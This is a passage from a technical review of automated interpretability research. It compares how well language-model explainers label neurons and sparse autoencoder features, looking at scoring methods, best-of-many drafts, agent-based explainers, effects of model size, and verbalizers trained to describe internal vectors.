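The difficulty of labelling seems to lie largely in the neuron, or in the test that human and automated labels both have to pass, and less in the labeller. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, the middle half of fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86 for Llama 70B's labels and from 0.66 to 0.85 for a person's. The two distributions are almost the same, with a similar share of failures. Choi and colleagues found that human and automated labels for the same neuron tended to score well or badly together, with either of two scorers.

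The type of unit being labeled can also affect scores more than the choice of explainer. Llama 70B's labels had a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for Gemma's SAE features but 0.62 for its neurons, even though the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. This gap is more than twice the gap between Llama 8B and Llama 70B as explainers. For the features of an SAE with random weights, which should have no meaning to describe, the median was 0.55.

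One way to isolate the explainer's performance is to test it on units with known descriptions. Atkinson and Feucht summarize such a test of SASC, which uses a language model to summarize the short phrases that most activate a unit. The researchers who ran the test built artificial units that responded to set topics or styles, such as mathematics or sarcasm, and SASC recovered 88% of the intended descriptions. When they added a lot of noise or restricted the text, it recovered about 67%. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that the 88% figure is too high because the text came from the same dataset as the descriptions. Even so, the result suggests that an explainer usually finds a short description when one exists.

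The limits of short labels can't fully explain the plateau, because people beat models on simulation. Writing many drafts and keeping the best also raises scores considerably, as the next part of this section describes.

#### Prompts made for one model

Paulo and colleagues refined their prompt on Llama 3.1 before using it with Claude, and they suggest that Claude might have done better with its own prompt. One would expect a small difference in favour of Llama 70B if Claude were the more capable model but the prompt suited it less well.

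The prompt's wording and layout affect scores. Choi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to compare two ways of presenting passages. Marking the most active tokens in otherwise normal text gave better labels than OpenAI's original list of tokens and activations, which breaks up the text. One worked example in the prompt also gave better labels than several. Changes that help one model may hurt another, so these findings don't show how much a tailored prompt would improve Claude's labels.

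#### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one part of the procedure and repeat the comparison with weak and strong explainers.

| Suspected limit | What to change | Result if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the prompt | Add longer passages and inactive near misses | Strong explainers gain more than weak ones |
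| Scoring | Keep the labels, use a stronger scorer and harder items | Claude's labels overtake Llama 70B's |
| Features | Plant features with known descriptions | Strong and weak explainers both recover them |
| Prompt wording | Tune the prompt for each explainer on separate features | Claude overtakes Llama 70B |

Paulo and colleagues used Llama 70B as the explainer every time they varied the length of passages, the number of examples and the wording of the prompt. Llama 70B gained little from additional context, but a model that can use more context might gain more. Of the four explanations, the near-miss problem seems the most promising to test first, because adding inactive passages to the prompt is easy and the same reasoning applies to an explainer of any size. The test would also need the harder scoring items, because an improvement might not show without them.

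### More drafts and a trained explainer

Choi and colleagues raised scores without using a larger model, by keeping the best of many drafts. An example from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B shows why this works. The neuron is active on fragments such as "ab" in "stab" or "LAB", and on the equivalent letters in Russian. These are the five drafts that the researchers print, slightly shortened:

| Draft | Score |
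|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The average score is 0.25, and the best is 0.86. The explainer could find the pattern but usually didn't. If each draft has a probability p of finding it, at least one of k drafts will do so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 0.2, five drafts succeed 67% of the time and 25 drafts more than 99%. A better explainer that doubled p would still fail 60% of the time with a single draft. More drafts can therefore substitute for a more capable model, but only on features that the weaker model sometimes gets right.

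The average scores rise quickly over the first few drafts and then approach a limit, following a power law. The researchers fitted this curve to results for up to 25 drafts, and it correctly predicted the scores for up to 50.

Training moved the limit. Choi and colleagues did this in stages:

1. GPT-4o mini wrote 50 drafts for each of 2,000 random neurons, and the scorer picked the best.
2. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to produce the winning label directly from the passages.
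3. The fine-tuned model wrote 25 drafts for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and the best of these became the published labels.
4. The labels for 8,000 of those neurons served as training data for a second explainer, based on Llama 3.1 8B.

The 8B explainer scored higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini whose labels it had learned from, though training on those labels helped much less than the first round of fine-tuning. On the fitted curves, each trained model also had a higher limit than its teacher, so no number of drafts from the teacher would reach the student's best scores. In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, an 8B model without such training was clearly the weakest of the three language models. Once an explainer has been trained for the task, its size is thus a poor guide to the quality of its labels.

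The published labels, which came from the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini rather than the 8B model, also outscored a human expert's. On 100 neurons, the model averaged 0.61 and the expert 0.55, and the model's label was better for 75 of them. With an ordinary Llama 70B as the scorer, the model's lead was smaller, and its label was better for 65. The expert had performed best of four candidates and could check scores and revise, but wrote only about three drafts per neuron, compared with the model's 25. The result therefore shows that a model with many attempts can beat a person with a few, but not that a single label from the model is better than one from the person. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, where models did not choose among drafts, the human scored higher on simulation.

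Selecting the best draft also inflates its score, because some drafts do well on the test passages by luck. Choi and colleagues measured this by scoring the chosen labels again on new passages, where the average score differed by only 0.04. They used new passages for the comparison with the expert, so luck in the selection does not explain that result. Any flaw in the score still affects the method, because both the selection of drafts and the training favor labels that score highly.

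### Explainers that test their own labels

An explainer that can run experiments can write its own near misses instead of waiting for them to turn up in the text. For example, it can write a sentence with "can't stop", run it through the subject model and see whether the feature is active. In 2023, OpenAI tried a simple version in which GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its own label, received the neuron's real activations on them and revised the label. This raised the labels' scores.

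MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues built for image models, goes further by planning and running experiments. Atkinson and Feucht explain that GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, receives a set of tools and a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to. It can look up the images that most activate the neuron, generate new images from a description, edit existing ones and keep a log of its results. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs on grass, for instance, MAIA can replace the grass with sand and check whether the neuron still activates. It then uses the result to plan the next experiment.

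The researchers compared MAIA's labels with those from a one-step method called MILAN and from people using the same tools as MAIA. GPT-4 turned each label into 14 image prompts, seven for images that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. For every label, a separate copy of GPT-4 then chose, from all 42 prompts, the seven most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely. If a label is good, the neuron's activation should differ greatly between the two groups. In another test, on artificial neurons with known descriptions, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's labels to MILAN's and marginally preferred them to those written by people.

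These results show that GPT-4V can reach about human level on image neurons when it runs experiments, but not how much the experiments help, because MILAN also uses a different explainer. *SAGE* (2025) applies the agent approach to SAE features in language models, as does InterpAgent, which costs 34 times as much as asking once.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures more cleanly what revision adds. Its system divides the work between several agents, all but one of which use GPT-4o. The first writes a long description of every pattern it can see in the passages. The second splits this description into separate conditions, and a third groups similar conditions, so that a neuron with several meanings gets several labels. For each group, a refinement agent reads the earlier labels and their scores and proposes eight better candidates per round, for up to five rounds. The system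 keeps the label with the highest simulation score.

The researchers ran the system with and without the refinement agent on 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. The table gives averages over the layers, calculated from their results.

| Subject model | Meanings per neuron | Candidates per neuron, at most | Score without refinement | Score with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
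| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9 | 198 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.4 | 95 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3 | 93 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The gain is between 0.05 and 0.10 in every layer and levels off after about five rounds. Labelling one Llama neuron this way can take nearly 200 candidate labels from GPT-4o, and a scorer has to test each one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the additional computation may make the method impractical for very large models or for labelling every neuron.

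Part of the gain may also come from luck in the selection. The system uses scores to choose among up to 40 candidates for each meaning, while the version without refinement takes a representative label without looking at scores. When Choi and colleagues chose the best of 25 drafts, they found a difference of 0.04 between old and new passages, which is as large as most of the improvement reported for Llama. The experiment also doesn't show that feedback helps, because keeping the best of 40 independent drafts might have worked as well. The refinement agent receives scores but can't test sentences of its own, so it doesn't get the evidence about near misses that would make experiments useful.

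These methods change the quality premise, because better labels have come from spending more computation on each label, and from training on the results, at least as clearly as from using a larger model. A laboratory can use these methods today, but they add computation for every feature, which works against the falling cost per label that the argument also needs. The exception is training, which happens only once and can produce a small explainer.

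### Reasoning models and newer frontier models

The strongest explainers in these comparisons are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024. None of the comparisons includes a model trained to reason at length before answering or a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, so the plateau is untested on the models that matter most to the argument. Recent projects still use older or mid-sized explainers. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses models of 24 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-5 mini labelled the features for a map of SmolLM2, but without scores.

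Experiments with older models offer little guidance, but they show no benefit from reasoning. When Paulo and colleagues prompted Llama 70B to reason step by step, the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76 and the detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.73. Choi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini's labels, perhaps because the drafts became more alike. EleutherAI observed that Llama tended to focus on irrelevant details and produce vague labels when it reasoned, but suspected that the model's size and compression were partly responsible.

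A model trained to reason might instead draft a label, check it against each of the 40 passages and discard it if it failed. Sampling many drafts and scoring them outside the model achieves roughly the same thing. This checking would help with patterns that are visible in the passages but easy to overlook, like the "ab" fragments, though not with near misses that the passages don't contain.

The missing comparison would be inexpensive. At the 2024 prices used earlier, labelling 500 features with a frontier model costs about $10, including a thousand tokens of reasoning for each feature. Using Llama 70B to score those labels by detection and fuzzing on 200 passages each adds about $13.

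## Whether the features of larger models are harder to describe

Each of those comparisons changed the explainer and kept the subject model fixed. But the argument that labelling will keep up is about growing subject models, whose features could become harder to describe for three reasons. A larger model may represent things that are harder to put into words. Researchers also usually train a wider dictionary for it, and widening the dictionary changes the features even if the model stays the same. Finally, a wide dictionary contains more rare features, which may be harder to label than common ones.

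### Larger subject models

The most discouraging result is from OpenAI's 2023 project, which applied the same method to neurons in subject models of different sizes. Atkinson and Feucht report that scores "plummet" as the subject model grows. OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain, and scores fell with depth in GPT-2 XL.

Polysemantic neurons could produce this result even if every concept in the larger model were easy to describe. Suppose a neuron responds equally often to m unrelated things and its label names one of them. Precision is then 1 and recall is 1/m, so the correlation is about √(1/m), which is 0.71 for two things and 0.35 for eight. If each neuron in a larger model responds to more concepts, scores will fall. An SAE is meant to prevent this by giving each concept its own feature.

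Neuron scores are a poor guide to feature scores. Paulo and colleagues measured both in two subject models of similar size. Each cell gives the median fuzzing score followed by the median detection score.

| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 32 most active neurons per token | 0.62, 0.59 | 0.55, 0.53 |
| SAE features, residual stream | 0.76, 0.74 | 0.81, 0.83 |

Labels for Llama's neurons did little better than random labels, which score 0.51, yet Llama's features scored higher than Gemma's. The two dictionaries differ in width and training, so Llama's features may not be inherently easier to label. But a model can evidently have easily labeled features even when its neurons are almost impossible to label. Depth also affects features differently from neurons. Gemma's features scored lowest in the earliest layers and roughly the same in all later ones, so OpenAI's suggested reason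 may not apply to SAEs.

*SAEVerbalizer* reports results that can be combined to compare subject models of different sizes. Meng and colleagues trained explainers to read decoder directions. To get reliable labels for training, they had the language model Qwen3-30B check Neuronpedia's labels for dictionaries of 262,144 features at four depths in each of three Gemma 3 models. A label qualified if Qwen3-30B gave at least 4 out of 5 for both the consistency of the feature's activating examples and the precision of the label, and if the label fitted at least seven eighths of the examples.

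Meng and colleagues don't give the number of labels that qualified. But they reserved 2,200 features per dictionary for testing and then used the largest training set the supply allowed, out of 12,000, 24,000 and 48,000. Those choices put limits on the share of each dictionary that qualified:

| Depth in the model | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 10–19% | 10–19% | over 19% |
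| Half | 5–10% | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| About two thirds | 10–19% | 10–19% | 10–19% |
| About 85% | over 19% | over 19% | 10–19% |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but about the same share of its features have good labels. The ranges are wide enough that the true share could change by nearly a factor of two, but not drop as sharply as OpenAI found for neurons. The more serious limitation is that all the dictionaries have the same width. If the 27B model represents more concepts, a dictionary of this width probably includes only the more common ones, and the rest could be harder to describe.

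Meng and colleagues also measured how often their trained explainers' labels agreed with Neuronpedia's. For features from the whole dictionary, a quarter of the way through each model, agreement was 14.6% for the 1B model, 35.2% for the 4B model and 49.2% for the 27B model. Each explainer was a modified copy of its subject model, so the larger models' explainers may have been better even if their features were no easier to describe. When the 27B explainer labeled the 1B model's features, using a learned conversion between the two models' activations, agreement was still only 17.4%. The small explainer may therefore not have been the main problem, although the conversion could have lost information.

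Fuzzing scores are a doubtful way to settle whether larger models' features are harder to describe. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar scores for SAE features from trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from copies of those models with random weights. If a test barely separates a trained model from one that has learned nothing, equal scores for a small and a large model are weak evidence that their features are equally easy to describe.

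### Wider dictionaries on the same model

For a fixed subject model, a wider dictionary seems to help. Paulo and colleagues compared two dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B:

| Dictionary | Median fuzzing | Median detection |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 16,384 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The 0.03 difference in fuzzing scores is half the difference between Llama 8B and Llama 70B as explainers. Scores may rise because a wider dictionary separates concepts that a narrower one mixes together, but they could also rise because specific features are easier to tell apart from random text.

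Suppose a narrow dictionary has one feature for all seven days of the week, and the explainer labels it "weekdays". A scorer will reject the passages about Saturday and Sunday. If the days are equally common, the label's recall is 5/7 and its detection score is about 0.86. In a wider dictionary, the feature splits into seven, with labels such as "Saturday". Each label has only one word to cover, so its detection score is close to 1.

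The new labels could still be wrong. If the Saturday feature is active only when Saturday is a day off, the label "Saturday" is too broad, but random inactive passages will seldom reveal the mistake, just as they seldom reveal the problem with the label "stop". Some of the rise in scores with width is therefore to be expected, because the test gets easier.

The comparison also leaves out many of the wider dictionary's rarest features. Scoring a feature requires 100 passages in which it is active, and in the researchers' sample of text, about 30% of the wider dictionary's features were active no more than 200 times, compared with about 10% of the narrower one's. In the worst case, none of these features were tested and all would have scored below the median. The median for the full dictionary would then be about 0.68 for the wider one and 0.71 for the narrower one, which would reverse their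 order.

Meng and colleagues' results also point the other way. They used one explainer on two dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma 3 27B. For features from the whole dictionary, its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 65.9% of the time at a width of about 65,000 and 56.1% at 262,144, even though the explainer had trained only on the wider dictionary. This test compares labels with each other, so it doesn't get easier when features are rare. It instead favors general features, because the judge accepted labels that were broader or narrower than the reference, and a general feature allows more such matches. Whether width helps or hurts therefore depends on the test. The most informative comparison would use near misses as the inactive passages, but nobody has published one.

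### Rarer features within one dictionary

The Matryoshka training behind the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries makes it possible to compare general and specific features within one SAE. Leaving out the term for sparsity, the loss has the form

loss = E(m₁) + E(m₂) + … + E(n)

where E(m) is the error when the SAE rebuilds the activations from its first m features alone. A feature near the front of the list affects every term in the sum, and one near the end affects only the last. Training therefore tends to fill the front with features that reduce the error on a lot of text. A "days of the week" feature is useful on about seven times as many tokens as a "Friday" feature, so it is more likely to be near the front, where features have low index numbers.

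Meng and colleagues tested their explainers on 200 low-index features and on 1,000 features from the whole dictionary. At layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, after training on 12,000 labelled features, the explainer agreed with Neuronpedia on 80.5% of the low-index features and 49.2% of those from the whole dictionary. This 31-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. Poor reference labels are also unlikely to explain it, since every feature in both sets had passed the strictest version of the filter.

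Low-index features also needed less training. With 1,500 training examples, agreement was 74.0% on low-index features and 41.3% on the whole dictionary. With 48,000 examples, it rose to 80.5% and 56.1%, so additional training mostly helped with the less general features.

The pattern did not hold for the narrower dictionary at the same layer, where agreement was 56.5% for low-index features and 65.9% for the whole dictionary. Meng and colleagues offer no explanation. The index is also only an indirect measure of rarity, because a feature's position depends on both how often it is active and how much it reduces the error. Sorting features by how often they are active would be a more direct test.

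All of these percentages describe features that already had good labels. To see how typical such features are, Meng and colleagues read the strongest activating examples of 200 random features from layer 31 of the 27B model:

| What they found | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No coherent pattern in the examples | 155 | 77.5% |
| A pattern, but an inaccurate label | 22 | 11% |
| A pattern and an accurate label | 23 | 11.5% |

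A better explainer could have corrected the 22 inaccurate labels, but with the same examples it could have done little about the other 155 features unless it found patterns that the researchers missed. For this dictionary, explainer quality is a much smaller problem than the lack of visible patterns.

This result is compatible with the scores that Paulo and colleagues report, though it looks far worse. A label that fits only half of a feature's active passages, and no inactive ones, gets a detection score of 0.75, about the median for Gemma 2 9B. A person reading the same passages could reasonably say they have no coherent pattern. The sample covers one dictionary at the depth where the fewest labels qualified, so other layers are probably better. The sample can't show that large models are worse without a similar reading of a small model's features.

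### Features that example texts describe badly

#### Output features

Some features look incoherent because the example texts show what activates them and not what they do. For instance, one output feature makes Gemma 2 9B produce words related to reputation, but the label based on its example texts got a detection score of only 0.6.

The feature is active where a word about reputation is likely to come next. To recognize such places from the text, an explainer has to predict the subject model's output, which means reproducing some of its computation. Paulo and colleagues expect this to become difficult when the subject model is highly capable and working on hard tasks. The feature's effect on the output may stay easy to describe, because the explainer only has to identify what the promoted words have in common. In their experiments on output features, Llama 3.1 8B both wrote and scored the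 labels, whereas the 70B model wrote the labels based on example texts.

Output features probably account for only some of the poor scores. The link between low fuzzing scores and high intervention scores was slight in layer 32 and even weaker in early layers, where nearly all features had low intervention scores. It was also weaker in the last layer, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify.

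Researchers can look for output features without running text through the model. A language model's last step multiplies its final activation vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the same matrix shows which tokens the feature directly promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used lists of these tokens to improve the feature descriptions that a language model writes, an approach they call output-centric.

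*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) doesn't use an explainer. It multiplies the encoder's weights for each feature by the model's token embeddings to find the input tokens that tend to activate the feature. It calls a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. Llama 3 70B judged samples of the features without being shown the method's classifications, and its judgments mostly matched them.

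In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features with a coherent set of output tokens rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The share with coherent input tokens was high in the first layers but negligible after the first third of the model. This suggests that labels based on input text work best for early layers and labels based on output work best for late ones, at least for features tied to particular words.

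Liu and Deng tested the predictions by setting semantic features to zero and measuring the change in the model's score for the token most closely tied to each one. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across the sets of tests, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matching strength that were active at the same position. A token list can therefore correctly predict one effect of a feature, which a label based on example texts isn't meant to do.

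Many features fail both tests. On average, 24.0% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6% in Gemma 2 9B had coherent output tokens. These figures are close, but that is weak evidence about the effect of model size, because Liu and Deng set the thresholds separately for each model. The share was lowest in the middle layers of both models. The middle layers of Gemma 3 were also where the fewest of Neuronpedia's labels qualified.

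One possible reason is that some features direct attention instead of representing a word or topic. A feature can change which earlier tokens a token attends to, or how much later tokens attend to it. Such a feature may have a precise function without being tied to particular input or output tokens. Liu and Deng find that involvement in attention peaks in the middle layers. A useful label would have to describe an operation, such as "helps later words attend to the subject of the sentence", but researchers usually ask the explainer only what the examples have in common.

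#### Features that depend on long contexts

Other features depend on text outside the passages that the explainer is given. For example, a feature might be active on a character's name only if the story revealed 200 tokens earlier that the character is lying. An explainer given 32-token passages would find the feature active on a series of names and label it "names of people".

Paulo and colleagues leave such features for later work, noting that scoring takes little compute, which makes bad labels easy to filter out. This label might well survive the filter. If a fifth of random passages contain a person's name, the scorer accepts every active passage and rejects 80% of the inactive ones, for a detection score of 0.90. The label would rank well above the median even though it leaves out lying. A longer passage would help only if the explainer identified the relevant sentence, and the scorer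 would also need inactive passages about characters who tell the truth.

Nobody has counted such features, but an earlier result gives a rough limit for one kind. Only 1% of the features in the wider Gemma 2 9B dictionaries never activated on 256-token passages from the Pile, so at most about 1% need more context than that to activate. Features that depend on text between 32 and 256 tokens back could be much more common, and the standard prompt omits that text too. Larger subject models may well have more of both kinds, since they are better at following long documents.

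### Concepts that the explainer lacks

A more fundamental worry is that a capable subject model may use concepts its explainer doesn't have. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites a review by Bereska and Gavves, who see no principled reason why SAE features should be interpretable to people and think the features might become less interpretable as models grow. Suppose a model has a feature for a regularity in protein sequences that no biologist has noticed. An explainer that doesn't know the regularity would find nothing in common among the sequences that activate the feature, and more examples or more drafts of the label might not help.

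The argument combines two separate problems. If the weaker explainer lacks the concept, a laboratory could use a stronger one, perhaps the subject model itself. If human language lacks a word for the concept, even that explainer would have to replace the short phrase with a longer description built from familiar concepts, as a textbook does when it introduces a new term, and people might need some training to understand it.

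A commenter in *New OpenAI Paper*, a forum discussion of the 2023 project, objects that the argument is based on confusing the whole model with its parts. The commenter accepts that an explainer must be capable enough to give useful interpretations, but sees no obvious reason why a larger subject model should require a more capable explainer. A larger model has more parts to describe, but each part may be no more complicated than before. This is plausible for a feature that responds to one city or one software library, and most of the additional features in a wider dictionary may be like that. It is less convincing for features that carry the result of a long computation, which Paulo and colleagues expect to be hard to describe from their inputs.

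The evidence for a concept gap in language models is weak. A concept gap could explain OpenAI's falling neuron scores, but a simpler explanation is that larger models have more polysemantic neurons. A concept gap could also explain the 155 features without a visible pattern, but so could long-context features, attention features or training faults. The share of good labels was about as low halfway through Gemma 3 1B as halfway through the 27B model. A model with a billion parameters is unlikely to have many concepts that a modern explainer lacks, so unfamiliar concepts are probably not the main reason for the missing labels.

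Vision models give mixed evidence. A well-known graph illustrates the idea that models become harder to understand and then easier. In the forum thread *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, the person who drew it calls the idea a vague intuition. His examples are a digit classifier with one hidden layer, which is very hard to understand, and AlexNet, a much larger network with quite a few neurons that people can interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* systematically tested nine models with human participants. Neither model size nor the amount of training data affected how well people could interpret the units, and the newest models seemed less interpretable than older ones.

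The clearest results in the other direction are for language models trained to be interpretable. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues built a list of more than 33,000 human concepts and added a component that makes the model's predictions pass through them, with a separate channel for everything else. They trained these models across a thousandfold range of computing power, and the models trained with more computing power recognized the concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of each prediction. A later Guide Labs analysis, *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), separates the effects of model size and training data. Larger models learned the concepts more reliably and kept them more distinct, and more training data brought the models closer to human concepts.

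These results show that a model's capability and its use of human concepts can grow together when training rewards it. They don't show that the same happens in an ordinary model with an SAE added after training. The tests also start from a list of human concepts, so they can measure how well a model uses those concepts but can't identify any others.

Most labelling experiments could not have detected a concept gap, because the explainer was more capable than the subject model. GPT-4 labelled GPT-2 XL, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled Gemma 2 9B. To detect one, a weak and a strong explainer could each label features from two subject models, one small and one more capable than the weak explainer. If the subject's concepts are the obstacle, the strong explainer should outperform the weak one by more on the capable model's features than on the small model's. If the difference is the same for both models,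 the difficulty is more likely to come from the examples or from the features themselves.

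## Explainers that read a model's internal vectors

An explainer that works from text can only label what a feature's activating examples show, and for many features the examples show no pattern. A verbalizer is a language model trained to describe an internal vector that researchers insert into its own computation, so it needs no examples. In principle, it could label a feature that no collected text has activated. If it is a copy of the subject model, it also starts with the same concepts.

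### From a vector to a label

Each token enters a language model's residual stream as a vector called an embedding. A feature's decoder direction is a vector in the same stream, so a researcher can put it in place of a word's embedding and ask the model what the word means.

SelfIE and Patchscopes, two methods from 2024, explain a model's internal vectors without any training. They insert a vector into a prompt and let the model complete the text. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried SelfIE with a prompt that asks what a word means, putting the vector in the word's place. The answers depend on the vector's length, so they tried five lengths, up to 50 times the original, and kept the best answer.

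Models do this poorly without training. When Meng and colleagues gave an untrained Gemma 3 27B the directions of its own features, its answers agreed with the reference labels for 1.6% of them. After training on 1,500 labelled features, agreement was 36.4%. The training has four steps:

1. The researchers take a dictionary that a text-based explainer has already labelled, usually from Neuronpedia.
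2. They insert one feature's decoder direction into the model, together with a fixed prompt such as "The target concept is:".
3. They adjust the model's weights to make the known label more likely as the next text.
4. After thousands of features, they insert directions that the model has not seen and let it write the labels.

The quantity that training lowers is the usual one for language models:

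loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | prompt, v, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here v is the inserted vector and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the label. For the feature active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the model receives a vector of a few thousand numbers and has to produce a phrase about stopping, although the text of the prompt doesn't mention stopping.

Research groups differ in where they insert the vector. Li and colleagues put it in place of an embedding, before the first layer. Meng and colleagues add it at the layer the feature comes from, to the last four tokens of the prompt:

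h′ = h + α n v / ‖v‖

In this formula, h is the activation at a token, n is the average length of the activations at those four tokens, and α sets the strength. The exact strength matters little once the model is trained for it. Agreement stayed between 50.6% and 53.6% for values of α from 0.1 to 1, but fell to 18.9% only at 0.01.

### Whether a model reads itself best

Li and colleagues trained several explainer models to label the features of Llama 3.1 8B, using the dictionaries from *Llama Scope*. Some explainers were Llama 3.1 8B itself or closely related models, one was a model of the same size from another company, and one was much larger.

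A vector from one model has no meaning in an unrelated one. Activations in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 4,096 numbers, but the hundredth number in one has no connection with the hundredth in the other. For Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers therefore added a projection, a matrix that converts the subject's vectors into the explainer's. They trained it together with the explainer, starting from random values. For the 70B model, they also tried a projection trained beforehand to convert the 8B model's activations into the 70B model's on the same text.

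| Explainer | Similarity to reference label | Simulation, features | Simulation, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the subject) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
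| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| SelfIE, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
| Reference labels | 100 | 43.3 | – |

All scores are multiplied by 100. The first column shows GPT-4.1 mini's average rating of how well each new label matched Neuronpedia's on a five-step scale, so 76.2 does not mean that 76.2% of the labels were right. The last column shows how the explainers did on a kind of input they were not trained on, the whole residual-stream vector at one token of ordinary web text.

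Li and colleagues conclude that how similar an explainer is to the subject model matters more than its size. They measured similarity by checking whether the subject's feature directions respond to the same tokens in both models. The correlation was 0.94 for Llama 3 8B, 0.89 for the Instruct model, 0.54 for the 70B model after conversion, and about zero for Qwen3-8B. The explainers' scores roughly follow this order.

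The evidence is strong for full activations but much weaker for labelling a dictionary. On full activations, the 70B model did worse than even the untrained 8B model, although the SelfIE score benefits from choosing the best of five answers. On dictionary labelling with the pre-trained projection, the 70B model came within about two points of the 8B model on similarity and matched it on simulation. Qwen3-8B, which initially had almost no likeness to the subject, still reached 70.3. The safer conclusion for dictionaries is that having nearly nine times as many parameters did not help.

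Even that conclusion depends on how the researchers trained the 70B model. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. LoRA worked about as well as full training for the 8B model (76.0 against 76.2), but that model needed no projection. When the 70B model's projection started from random values, LoRA could change it only in limited ways. Qwen3-8B's projection also started from random values, but the researchers trained it fully, which may explain why Qwen3-8B beat the 70B model with the random projection. A fully trained 70B explainer might overtake the 8B model, but nobody has published that test.

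Another of their experiments doesn't need the projection, because no vector passes from one model to the other. A model answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, and the explainer predicts what the answer would be without the hint. Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers exactly 83.4% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B, after training on the same task, predicted Qwen's answers 58.1% of the time. For Llama's answers, Llama scored 63.8% and Qwen 56.7%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did. But a copy of a model can do this task by answering the question itself, so the result provides little evidence about reading internal vectors.

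Factors other than the explainer's likeness to the subject model also matter. When Li and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B as the subject, an exact copy of it got an average similarity rating of 43.5 as the explainer. The chat version got 57.1, although its activations are presumably less like the subject's. Llama 3.1 8B got 34.5, barely more than the 33.1 from copying the label of the most similar training feature in the same layer.

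The clearest practical advantage of a self-reading model is needing fewer labels. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, less than 1% of the training set, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final similarity rating, while Qwen3-8B reached 35%.

### When explainer and subject grow together

If the best explainer of a model is a copy of that model, explainers get larger as the models they explain do. Meng and colleagues tested this arrangement on Gemma 3, with a separate verbalizer for each model and layer. After training on 12,000 features, each verbalizer labeled 1,000 unseen ones. The table gives the percentage of these labels that agreed with Neuronpedia's.

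| Depth in the model | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a quarter | 19.6% | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Half | 18.7% | 29.4% | 39.4% |
| About two thirds | 8.9% | 21.9% | 40.3% |
| About 85% | 3.9% | 11.2% | 24.5% |

These features passed the looser of the researchers' two quality filters, so the figures differ slightly from the earlier ones for the stricter filter. The figures are percentages of features, not average ratings, so they can't be compared with Li and colleagues' scores.

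Agreement rises with model size at every depth. This is the most encouraging pattern in the evidence that labelling will keep up, because OpenAI found the reverse for neurons in 2023. But the subject and the explainer grow together here, so the table doesn't separate their effects.

Meng and colleagues separated the two by having the 27B verbalizer read the smaller models' features through the learned adapter mentioned earlier, which is a single matrix plus a constant. They trained the adapter, without labels, to turn the small model's activations on a text into the large model's activations on the same text. They then multiplied the small model's decoder directions by the matrix and gave the results to the 27B verbalizer.

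| Features from | Read by the same model | Read by the 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.6% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | – |

The 27B verbalizer gained less than one point on the 1B model's features, which could easily be chance, and it did worse on the 4B model's features than the 4B model itself. It had also trained on 48,000 labelled features, twice as many as the smaller verbalizers.

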